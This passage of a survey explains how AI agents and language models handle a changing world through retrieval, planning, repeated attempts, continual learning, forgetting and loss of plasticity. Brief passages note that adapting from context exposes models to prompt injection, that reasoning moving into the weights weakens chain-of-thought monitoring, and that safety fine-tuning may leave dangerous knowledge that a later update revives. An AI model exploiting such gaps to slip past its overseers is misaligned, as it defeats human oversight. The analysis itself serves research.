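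The belief network is itself amortized, and it reflects the environments it was trained on. The training procedure also resets the agent's belief whenever it draws a new environment, so the agent does not have to detect the change itself. In a drifting world nothing external resets the belief, and the agent has to learn from experience when its old evidence no longer applies.

### Context, retrieval and external memory

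Language models adapt in a similar way, called in-context learning, when the prompt contains new information. Cohen and colleagues, for example, put a new fact after the words "Imagine that". The information has to be specific enough. A version number alone did not help models write code for a changed library, but a page describing that version's changes would contain the missing facts.

Retrieval supplies such pages automatically. A system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) tested whether replacing the collection could update a frozen system. They asked the system who held each of 82 political offices whose holders had changed between late 2016 and late 2018, giving it a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other.

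| Copy of Wikipedia | Correct for the 2016 office-holders | Correct for the 2018 office-holders |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the documents updated the answers almost completely, without retraining. Some answers stayed out of date (the 12 per cent in the lower left), perhaps because the newer pages still mention former office-holders or because the weights had stored the old answers.

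Several parts of a retrieval system still come from training. The network that matches questions to passages may not recognize a new product name, and a model that is confident in an outdated answer may never search. Finding the right entry also gets harder as the collection grows, as it did for GPT-J with the longer list of edits.

An external memory can go stale too. If an agent notes in the morning that a file contains a certain function, and a colleague deletes the function at noon, the note will mislead the agent in the afternoon. Dating each note helps, but the agent still has to judge how quickly that kind of fact changes, as the learner with the two arms had to judge h.

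Genewein and colleagues suggest that the ability to adapt from context is plausibly what makes models vulnerable to prompt injection. If a model looks for signs that its situation has changed, other people can give it false ones.

### What a planner recomputes

Deliberation can do more than context alone, because the agent can work out consequences that nobody has written down. The planner in the two-room example relied on an up-to-date map, but a real planner takes much more than a map from training. A program that plans routes for a delivery van, for example, works out the next few turns in detail and relies on a stored estimate of how long the rest of the journey will take.

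| What the planner takes from training | A change in the city | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| The map | A bridge closes | Sends the van to the bridge |
| Estimates of the remaining time | Roadworks begin across town | Heads towards them until they come within the next few turns |
| Habits about which turns to consider | A lane once closed to vans opens | Never considers the lane |
| The goal | The owner now wants to save fuel, not time | Finds the fastest route |

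The game-playing program AlphaZero has the same parts. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes, it searches a tree of future moves with the help of a neural network, which estimates how good each position is and which moves look promising. If each position offers 30 moves, looking six moves ahead means examining 729 million sequences. If the network narrows the choice to three moves each time, only 729 remain. The saving is enormous, but if the rules changed so that a fourth move became the best, a search limited to those three would never find it. (AlphaZero's own search gives every move some chance, so it would get there eventually.)

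How far ahead an agent should plan depends on whether its model of the environment or its value estimates are out of date. Suppose the model is correct but the value estimate at the end of the plan is wrong by 100 units, and each step into the future counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent's valuation is then off by 100 with no planning, 35 with ten steps of planning, and 10 with 22 steps. But if the model is outdated, and each predicted step has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, a ten-step plan has only a 60 per cent chance of being right throughout, and longer plans rest on more false predictions.

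Drift also makes the current state uncertain. Conjecture notes that planning over beliefs about the state takes vastly more computation than planning from a known state, which is one reason search has worked better in board games than in open-ended settings. Even a planner with unlimited computation would find only the best solution to the problem as its model and goal describe it, so more planning cannot correct an outdated goal.

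### Trading training against thinking

Researchers have measured how far computation at decision time can replace computation in training when the world is fixed. In an early study, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board, and varied how much each program searched. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program needed about 15 times less search per move to play equally well, down to the minimum amount of search.

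Jones had expected search to need less compute than training and was surprised at how easily one replaced the other. His explanation is that search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that might come up. This also suggests why drift should favour search. Some training goes into situations that will no longer occur by the time the policy is used, whereas search always starts from the current situation. However, the rules of Hex never change, so Jones's exchange rate between training and search does not show how large this advantage is. How often the policy has to act before training takes less total compute than search is a separate calculation.

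A simple way to spend more computation with a language model is to make several attempts and keep one that passes a check, such as a program that passes its tests. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes these repeated attempts in the calculation of how to train a model. It recommends that developers who expect to make many attempts train a smaller model on far more text than they would if they considered training alone, because a smaller model needs less computation per attempt. The recommendation still held after further training on examples of good answers.

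The formula also shows how a stale policy can make deliberation ineffective. Suppose a model finds the right solution in 20 per cent of attempts, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89 per cent of the time. A software update then makes the old solution fail, and the model produces the new one only once in a thousand attempts. The chance of success in ten attempts falls to 1 per cent, and getting back to 89 per cent would take about 2,200 attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical argument that extra computation at decision time can succeed only if the model already gives good answers enough probability.

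This fits the tests by Cipollone and colleagues, in which longer reasoning did not stop models from falling behind on newer code libraries. Reasoning helped the models use what they knew, but they could not learn what had changed by reasoning alone. An agent that can read the current documentation or run the code has an advantage because it can gather new information at each step of its deliberation.

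### Do longer deliberations hang together?

If deliberation is to repair incoherence as well as staleness, it has to give consistent results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found some reason for doubt. They gave language models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right burner time is 30 minutes. A controller that always answers 26 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. One that answers 26 half the time and 34 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first controller and 1 for the second. It compares repeated answers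 to a single question, so it doesn't test coherence in the broader sense of choices that fit one set of preferences. A model could answer every question the same way each time and still have preferences that form a loop.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the share of variance was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had a clearly higher share of variance, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

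That comparison doesn't show that thinking longer causes the scatter. The lengths weren't assigned, and a model may think for longer when an attempt has already gone in an odd direction. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy rose and the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts, but it is better evidence of what happens when a developer lets a model think for longer.

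Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Total error fell in both cases, so a larger model can be more accurate even when a greater share of its remaining error is random.

When o4-mini answered science questions, averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts, up to 32, but left bias unchanged. This is a serious limitation for drift, because staleness is mostly bias. Suppose the controller for the old building deliberates noisily, and its answers have a mean of 19 minutes and a variance of 16, when the right time is now 30. Its mean squared error is 121 + 16 = 137. Averaging 32 attempts reduces this to 121.5, but no number of attempts can reduce it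 below 121, because they all rely on the same outdated information about the building.

Averaging is also hard to use when an agent acts in the world, because its actions often cannot be undone. It can draft 32 emails and choose the best one, but it cannot take back an email it has sent. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects it along the way, such as a check of the result after each step.

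### When people and animals plan

An agent that can both plan and use stored answers must choose between them. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain relies on whichever method's estimates are less uncertain. Stored values are unreliable at first because they take a lot of experience to learn. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but errors build up over a long chain of predicted steps. This would explain why habits in rats sometimes appear only after long training. On this account, planning should also keep control for longer over actions close to the reward, where the chain is short.

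When rewards drift, planning can correct estimates faster than learning a separate stored value for each action. Suppose three corridors lead to the same room, and an animal that has used all three finds the room empty. A planner can immediately lower its estimate for all three corridors. An animal that relies on stored values lowers only the value of the corridor it took, and has to try the other two before it corrects theirs. Simon and Daw (2011), in *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, showed through theory and simulation that stored values do worst, relative to planning, when rewards change quickly and outcomes have little noise. When outcomes are very noisy, both methods have to average over many of them, and the planner's advantage shrinks. In their experiment, people shifted between the two strategies as the theory predicted.

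Laboratory tasks do not always reward planning, which makes people's choices in them hard to interpret. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated the task psychologists most often used to distinguish planning from habit, and found that planning earned hardly any more than habit. They then designed a version in which planning earned more, partly by making the rewards drift faster, and participants planned more. The new version differed in several other ways, so the extra planning cannot be attributed to the drift alone. Still, the result suggests that people plan more when it is worth the effort, including in some changing environments.

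Conjecture contrasts this flexibility with AI systems that combine the two methods in a fixed way, for instance by always using a learned policy to start the search. Reasoning models have since become more flexible, as the varying reasoning lengths in experiments by Hägele and colleagues show. But these models learn when to reason during training. A model that has learned to answer a familiar question immediately will do so even if the answer changed last week, unless something in the question prompts it to reason first.

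### Putting the results of search back into the policy

An agent that plans its way to a better answer can also train its policy to give that answer directly. AlphaZero improved in this way: its search chose better moves than the network alone, the network learned to predict those moves, and the next search started from a better network. The method of de Vries and colleagues alternates between the same two steps. The planner looks for a policy q that maximizes

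the average total of reward − KL(q‖π),

where KL(q‖π) measures how far q departs from the current policy π. The network then learns to imitate q, which becomes the new π. With exact steps, repeating this leads to the best policy for an agent that is uncertain about its environment, provided that the first policy gives enough probability to every action.

The penalty keeps the search near actions that the policy already favours, which affects how quickly a stale policy recovers. Suppose π chooses between two actions, and a change in the world makes the one it picks only 0.1 per cent of the time better by 3 units of reward. The solution multiplies the odds of the better action by e³, or about 20, in each round, raising its probability to 2 per cent after one round, 29 per cent after two and 89 per cent after three. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The planner must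 also account for the change, or the network will learn to imitate outdated plans.

Some of the reasoning that language models used to write out is moving into the network as well. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models became better at solving problems without a chain of thought, the working a model writes before its answer, as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and developers use it to track progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. A forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and the ability to solve problems without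 a chain of thought.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the logarithm of perplexity on the company's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Written reasoning makes models far more capable but does not lower this number, so the improvement comes from better prediction of each next piece of text.

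Conjecture argued that powerful search inside a network was unlikely while each forward pass had a fixed length and no loops, but that new designs might change this. According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing an output. If so, a single answer from a frozen network may involve some deliberation as well as stored results.

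Deliberation that isn't written out still relies on the beliefs in the model's weights, and it makes those beliefs harder to inspect. If a model writes that it will address an invitation to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, a reader can see which fact is out of date and correct it. A reader given only the finished invitation sees the wrong name but not the outdated belief that led to it.

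## Updating the weights: continual learning and forgetting

Outdated information in a network's weights stays there until the weights change. Developers can retrain the model periodically or let it keep learning for as long as it is in use, which researchers call continual learning. Either way, they have to decide how far new data should override what the network has already learned.

### How far to move after each observation

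The simplest version of this choice involves the randomly wandering number from the earlier example, with steps of variance q and observation noise of variance σ². Instead of freezing its estimate, the agent now corrects it after every observation:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate).

K is the update gain. When K = 0, the estimate never changes, and when K = 1, it depends only on the latest observation.

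Let P be the expected squared error just after an update. By the next observation the number has moved again, so the error has grown to P + q. The best gain is the old estimate's share of the total uncertainty, K = (P + q)/(P + q + σ²), and an update with this gain brings the error back down to P = Kσ². Combining the two equations gives

K²/(1 − K) = q/σ².

With q = 0.01 and σ² = 1, K is about 0.095, so each observation moves the estimate by just under a tenth of the gap between them. The squared error levels off at 0.095. A frozen estimate that was perfect at the start has a larger error than that after ten periods. If the number moves as much as the noise (q/σ² = 1), the best gain rises to 0.618 and the error levels off at 0.618σ².

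Other gains also stop the error from growing, but at a higher level. The table uses q = 0.01 and σ² = 1.

| Gain K | Error from lagging behind | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

A low gain keeps evidence that is out of date, while a high gain discards evidence that is still good. The best gain depends on q, so a gain chosen for one rate of drift is no longer the best if the number starts to drift faster.

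### An agent too small for its world

A neural network has to make this choice for millions of facts and skills at once, with limited memory and computation. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose judging a continual learner by one objective, its long-run average reward:

the expected value of (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)/T as T grows without limit,

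where R₁ is the reward after the first step. The designer's task is to make this as large as possible within a fixed limit on computation. An agent can fall short by forgetting, which means losing information that is still useful, or through implasticity, which means failing to take in useful new information.

Suppose a van alternates between ten deliveries in the north of a city and ten in the south. The left lane is always faster in the north and the right lane in the south. After each trip the van's controller learns which lane was faster, but it can remember only one lane. If it always stores the latest answer, it forgets the other district's lane and chooses wrongly on the first trip after each crossing, which is 10 per cent of trips. If it never changes its first answer, it lacks plasticity and is wrong on 50 per cent of trips. A controller that could remember one lane per district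 would make at most one mistake in each.

For the controller with the small memory, the faster lane seems to switch every ten trips, even though the roads never change. Kumar and colleagues argue more generally that a stationary environment can look nonstationary to an agent too small to hold all of it, so the agent has to keep adapting. Its regret, the shortfall compared with an agent that knew everything from the start, typically persists, whereas researchers in conventional machine learning expect regret to shrink towards zero.

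If the van moved to the south for good, forgetting the northern lane would not lower average reward, which doesn't depend on memories that will never be useful again. It would still lower the score on the most common test of continual learning, accuracy on all earlier tasks.

### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

Networks often forget much more than their limited memory requires. The same weights contribute to many answers, and ordinary training on new data adjusts them only to reduce the error on those data, even if this makes old answers worse. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

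Backward transfer is a standard measure of forgetting, used in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024). It is the network's final accuracy on an earlier task minus its accuracy just after learning that task, averaged over all earlier tasks. If a network falls from 90 to 60 per cent on one earlier task and from 80 to 70 per cent on another, its backward transfer is −20 percentage points.

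Some remedies for forgetting add a penalty to the training objective. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data, and learning without forgetting penalizes changes to the network's outputs. Both also tend to slow new learning. Replay instead mixes some of the old data into the new training, so the training error rises if the network gets worse on the old data.

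Replaying a small amount of earlier training data can prevent forgetting. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a language model that had learned a reasoning skill by training repeatedly on the same worked solutions. Later fine-tuning damaged the skill, with an extra loss of 13.1 points. When the model's earlier training texts made up 6.25 per cent of each later batch, the extra loss fell to 1.1 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers did not try replay in their harsher rounds of later training. Showing the model a new correct solution each time it returned to a problem while first learning the skill also prevented the damage, so how well a skill survives depends partly on how the model learned it.

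Physics models show similar forgetting. *Frozen in Time* (2026) took a large model trained on simulations and fine-tuned it on data that included real experiments. The model forgot earlier tasks within a few passes through the new data. For flow around a cylinder, replay let it adapt to the experiments and still perform well on the simulations.

Replay requires the old data, which factories often cannot keep. Janetzky and colleagues therefore try to recover them from the network itself. In theory, when certain networks have finished training, their weights are approximately a weighted sum of the gradients at the training examples. The method, called ReCL, starts with random inputs x₁ to x_m and adjusts them, together with their multipliers λ₁ to λ_m, to minimize

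‖θ − Σ λᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²,

where θ stands for the old weights and ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output at xᵢ with respect to those weights. The resulting inputs resemble the old training data, and the network then trains on them along with the new data. The theory excludes some common components, such as bias terms, and each new task requires a further round of reconstruction.

*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning: Evidence From Manufacturing* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this work, applied the method at the engineering company Bosch. The researchers first used data from high-volume precision machining to predict when machines would need maintenance, and then used streaming data from other industrial machines. They report large gains in all their experiments, including those on public image collections. One of their reasons for not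 storing old data is governance. But if a rule forbids a company to keep certain data, rebuilding them from the weights may defeat the purpose of the rule.

### Eleven years of monthly updates

In TiC-LM, Li and colleagues tested replay on web text by simulating a developer who receives 114 monthly web crawls one at a time, from May 2013 to July 2024. Models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters first trained on 110 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the first month. They then trained on equal shares from the later months, which brought the total to 220 billion tokens or, in some runs of the larger model, 440 billion. The researchers tuned their methods on the first ten months only, because a real developer cannot tune on future data.

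Models trained only on each new month's text predicted that text well but had forgotten a lot after a few years. Lowering the peak learning rate from month to month helped somewhat, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, acts much like the gain K. Penalties on changing the weights or outputs did not prevent enough forgetting either. Replay, which mixes text from earlier months into the training, did prevent enough forgetting, but the proportion of new to old text mattered. With equal amounts from every month so far, only 1 per cent of the training text in the hundredth month would be new, and models trained this way did poorly on current text. Keeping the share of new text fixed worked better, for example with half new text and half spread over all earlier months.

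Continual training with a fixed share of replay and falling learning rates nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, and took 2.6 times less computation. The continual run used 440 billion training tokens, while the seven models in the series used 1.16 trillion in total. The last of the seven used only 220 billion, so a developer who wanted a single model in July 2024 would have used half as much computation by training it from scratch. Continual training saves computation for developers who need a current model throughout the period.

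Replay improved results on mathematics and NumPy but worsened them on StackOverflow and PyTorch, which change faster. In the random walk, likewise, a larger q calls for a larger K. A general language model covers both fast-changing and slow-changing subjects, so any single proportion of replay will be wrong for some of them.

### How much does a current language model forget?

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic result in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, using six existing models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They continued each model's pretraining on educational web pages crawled after its knowledge cutoff, then asked it questions drawn from daily news. Their main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. It rose by an average of 0.043 for events after the cutoff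 and 0.027 for events before it, with five of the six models improving on each set of questions. Every model's average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original value.

The researchers attribute the lack of forgetting mainly to the data. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the addresses in each crawl were new, so training on recent crawls also replayed much of the old web. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also kept pages that recurred from month to month, and their models still forgot. However, those models went through 113 updates instead of one and were tested on predicting old web text in general, a more demanding test than answering questions about the news.

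It is less clear how many new facts the models learned. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the last crawl in the training data, and scores on these rose by 0.028. Some of the gain must therefore come from something other than reading about the events, such as better general ability or more recent background knowledge. The gains were larger for more recent news, which suggests that the models also learned some new information. The researchers report results at the best learning rate for each model, which makes the gains look somewhat larger. Repeating two of the runs changed scores by up to 0.015.

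Stable averages also hid many changes in individual answers. On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model changed 25.3 per cent of its answers from wrong to right and 13.1 per cent from right to wrong. Some of these losses are probably due to chance. A model that guesses on half the questions, before and after the update, would on average go from right to wrong on 12.5 per cent of all questions. The net gain of 12.2 points does not show how many losses came from guessing and how many from lost knowledge. For self-driving cars, where one new failure can matter more than a better average, *ContinualDrive* (2026) compares each updated planner with the version it started from and counts the cases that got worse.

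Two findings affect how much work an update takes. A selected set of 6 billion tokens was as useful as a broader set of 40 billion. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, matched full training when the added set was large enough. The best learning rates for absorbing news and for general ability differed about tenfold. The Llama models, which had trained on the most text, mostly learned less than the others. This may be an early sign of the difficulty that long-trained networks have in learning, but six models are too few to establish the cause.

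Other methods avoid rewriting the shared weights. *Microfitting* (2026) trains a small adapter for each document in an organization's collection and reuses it whenever someone asks about that document. This spreads the work of reading the document over many questions, and updating one document need not change the adapters for the others. But the system has to pick the right adapter, and a question that spans several documents may need more than one. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) gives a model "sleep" phases, in which it consolidates recent information into longer-term memory.

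### What companies do with deployed models

The weights of a leading language model stay frozen after release, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Praising an answer doesn't change them, and a chatbot that seems to remember a user is reading notes from a separate database. Between releases, companies add knowledge by training on a mix of new and old data or by training adapters, and they supply other knowledge through retrieval and long contexts.

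Users then receive the new weights as a new version, often with a date in its name, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06. *Timing is Everything* (2026) points out that anyone can send the same query to successive versions, and that an attacker can use this to infer when particular data entered the training set.

*Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes how a company updates a 92-billion-parameter coding model used by more than 100,000 of its own developers. Between major updates, research teams fine-tune an existing copy of the model on each proposed data set. They check that the intended skill improves, that related skills benefit without unacceptable losses elsewhere, and that the gains hold up when the model runs inside different agent software. Only data sets that have gone through these checks become candidates for the next shared round of training.

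Daily updates are practical for smaller models. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, a system that predicts how fast AI training jobs will run on different hardware. Every night it retrains on roughly 750,000 job attempts from the previous 30 days, holding out the latest day's attempts for testing. The new model then goes into use without changes to the surrounding code. LEAP also chooses hardware for some of the jobs that later become its training data, so its predictions partly determine what it learns from.

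Kumar and colleagues regard retraining from scratch on a moving window as a common industrial method that could be improved. In their hypothetical example, a stock-trading agent trains a new network each month on the past twelve months of data. This approach wastes the computation used to train earlier networks, and the agent can never learn a skill that requires more than a year of data. However, a network trained from scratch cannot suffer catastrophic forgetting, and a fixed window is easy to manage.

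### How hard is continual learning?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve in the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The publication Transformer, which reports these views, also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects larger versions of existing systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without a special solution.

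Patel explains the reasoning behind that third position in a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. On this view, it matters little that training needs far more data than a person does, because developers spread the one-time cost over billions of sessions. New employees often take six months to become useful, but a model with a long enough context could keep six months of work in view without ever changing its weights. Patel doubts that this reasoning holds for tasks that a developer cannot rehearse. A thousand copies of a model can practise on identical copies of a software project, but they cannot all try the same Amazon checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel argues that experience from actual use is among the most valuable training data for such tasks, and that the laboratories are discarding it.

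Evidence from 2026 supports Amodei on one version of the problem, in which developers choose the data, train the model offline and test the result. They can add a year or more of recent text to a model of up to 8 billion parameters with little net forgetting, and modest replay protects older skills. None of the models in these studies learned from its own work.

The evidence on learning from experience is thinner. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual. It observes that developers still typically freeze such policies at deployment, and that fixing a policy after training only delays the problem. Some apparent progress also comes from methods that leave the weights unchanged. AI Engineer's *continual learning* notes that the first version of the Continual Learning Bench test compared stored conversations, retrieved memories and notepads, not methods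 that update the model.

In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal, then disabled one of its legs, changed the friction of the floor or moved the range of possible goals. The robot's network updated after every step, using only the latest experience. This raised success rates by up to 90 per cent over the pretrained policy. The four best versions also beat methods that learn from batches of experience, but that comparison uses the highest success rate each method reached, which favours methods that do well briefly and then decline. On object-handling tasks, performance declined over time, and recovery was limited in the more complex ones. The researchers did not test whether a robot that had learned to walk with a disabled leg could still walk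 normally once the leg was repaired.

Douglas's prediction therefore looks good if continual learning means safe periodic updates, but the published evidence does not yet show a deployed language model that improves its own weights through its work. If contexts become long enough, many jobs may not require such a model.

### Updates and behaviour trained in earlier

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model to be honest, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. To add recent knowledge, they can either update the pretrained model and repeat this later training, or update the finished model directly.

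Öncel and colleagues tried the first route with two of their models. After adding new text, they applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and then direct preference optimization, which trains it to favour better answers over worse ones. The gains in knowledge remained after fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced them in the Llama model but increased them in the OLMo model. These tests measured knowledge, so they don't show whether the updated models behaved as well as the originals. Developers who take this route must also pay to repeat the behavioural training with every update.

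Updating a finished model directly puts its trained behaviour at risk. Transformer warns that if a model learned from every user's feedback, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a network when fine-tuning removes a behaviour. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, like synonyms. In one experiment, each symbol had six expansions, and they then fine-tuned the networks on text that used only three of the six.

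The networks soon stopped producing the missing expansions, whose share of the output fell from about half to nearly zero. But when a missing expansion appeared earlier in a text, the networks still represented it much like its synonyms and predicted the next symbol correctly. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two losses depend differently on the learning rate η. The behaviour changes in response to a consistent signal in the data, so the number of steps this takes is proportional to 1/η. The understanding is lost through random noise in the updates, which moves the weights in a random walk. If each step has a variance proportional to η², the variance after k steps is proportional to kη², so the number of steps the weights take to drift a given distance is proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time before the behaviour disappears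 but quadruples the time before the understanding does. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss of understanding.

A transformer that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one showed a similar separation. Luo and colleagues did not test honesty or refusals, so applying the result to those behaviours is an inference. If the same pattern holds, safety training may stop a model from giving dangerous instructions while leaving the underlying knowledge intact, and a later update could bring the instructions back. An update that makes a model stop refusing such requests may also leave intact what it learned about recognizing them, in which case a short round of further training could restore the refusals.

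## Loss of plasticity: why long-trained networks learn less well

Updating the weights can fix a stale policy only if the network can still learn. Networks that have trained for a long time often learn new data more slowly, or less well, than a fresh network of the same design. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it is different from forgetting. If a heating controller moves to a second building and still heats it badly after months of training, when a new network would have learned to heat it well in weeks, the controller has lost plasticity, regardless of how well it could still heat the first building.

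Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, turn this into a number. Let Δ be the gap between the network's loss on a new task and the lowest loss that any network of that design could reach. After a fixed amount of training, the network has removed a fraction

ρ = 1 − (Δ after training) / (Δ before training)

of the gap, and its plasticity is the average of ρ over the tasks it might face. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.0. A fresh network goes from 3.0 to 1.2 in a thousand steps, so ρ is 0.9. An old network starts at 2.0, because some of its knowledge carries over, but only gets down to 1.5, so ρ is 0.5. Its head start hides the problem early in training.

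### Fitting and generalizing

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, distinguish loss of trainability, where a network fails to fit new data, from loss of generalizability, where it fits the data but does badly on examples it has not seen. To test for loss of trainability, researchers often give images random labels, which a network can only memorize, and check whether it can still memorize them. Loss of generalizability is easier to miss because training loss alone does not reveal it. Liu and Mou cite a 2020 study by Ash and Adams, in which networks that started with weights from earlier training fitted their training data faster than fresh networks but generalized worse.

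### Thousands of tasks in a row

Psychologists described the effect in small networks around 2000. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues established it for modern methods in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They paired up 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to make about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

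The networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did at best slightly better than a linear network, and at some learning rates they did worse. The linear network has no hidden layers and only adds up weighted pixels, but it started from scratch on every task, so its score did not decline.

Another experiment directly compared a long-trained network with a fresh one. The first learned to recognize five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on all the earlier kinds, so forgetting could not explain a drop in accuracy. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but after 40 kinds it fell behind, and at 100 it was 5 per cent less accurate.

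Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The robot walked well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the researchers held the friction constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. Even with constant friction, its training data were not stationary, because each change in how the robot walked changed the experience it learned from.

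### What changes inside the network

Many networks use units that pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. If a unit's input is negative for every image in the data, its output is always zero, and a small change in its incoming weights doesn't change that. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, so training leaves them as they are. Researchers call such a unit dead. In one test, Dohare and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a new way for each of 800 tasks, and up to a quarter of the units died.

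Weights also tend to grow during training, which can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. If the loss is 50u² + ½v², where u and v are the errors in two weights, any learning rate above 0.02 makes u overshoot further at every step. At 0.01, u reaches zero in one step, but v shrinks by only 1 per cent per step and needs about 230 steps to shrink by 90 per cent. Growth causes a different problem in networks that normalize their signals, where only the direction of a unit's weight vector matters. If the vector is twice as long, a step of ordinary gradient descent turns it only a quarter as far.

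The features that a layer computes can also become redundant. Effective rank measures this. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the layer's activity that lie along independent directions, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

A layer whose activity is spread equally over four directions has an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97 per cent of the activity and the other three have 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A new task may depend on distinctions that such a layer hardly represents.

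Liu and Mou also describe a 2024 proposal by Lewandowski and colleagues that long training removes directions of curvature. At the start, the loss curves along many directions in the space of weights, and training can make progress along all of them. Later it curves along fewer, and moving the weights along a flat direction doesn't reduce the loss. Dead units are a simple case, since the loss is flat along all their incoming weights.

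In reinforcement learning, part of the problem may lie in the data. Many agents store all their experience and train on random samples of it. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this weakens the gradient from new experience. After k episodes, the latest one makes up 1/k of the store. If the network already fits the earlier episodes as well as it can, they contribute no gradient, so the total is 1/k of what the new episode would produce alone, or 1 per cent after 100 episodes. This result is exact only for the last decision in an episode, because the targets for earlier decisions also change. Sampling recent experience more often improved learning in several algorithms. This mechanism is different from damage to the weights, because a fresh network training on the same store would also see little of the new experience.

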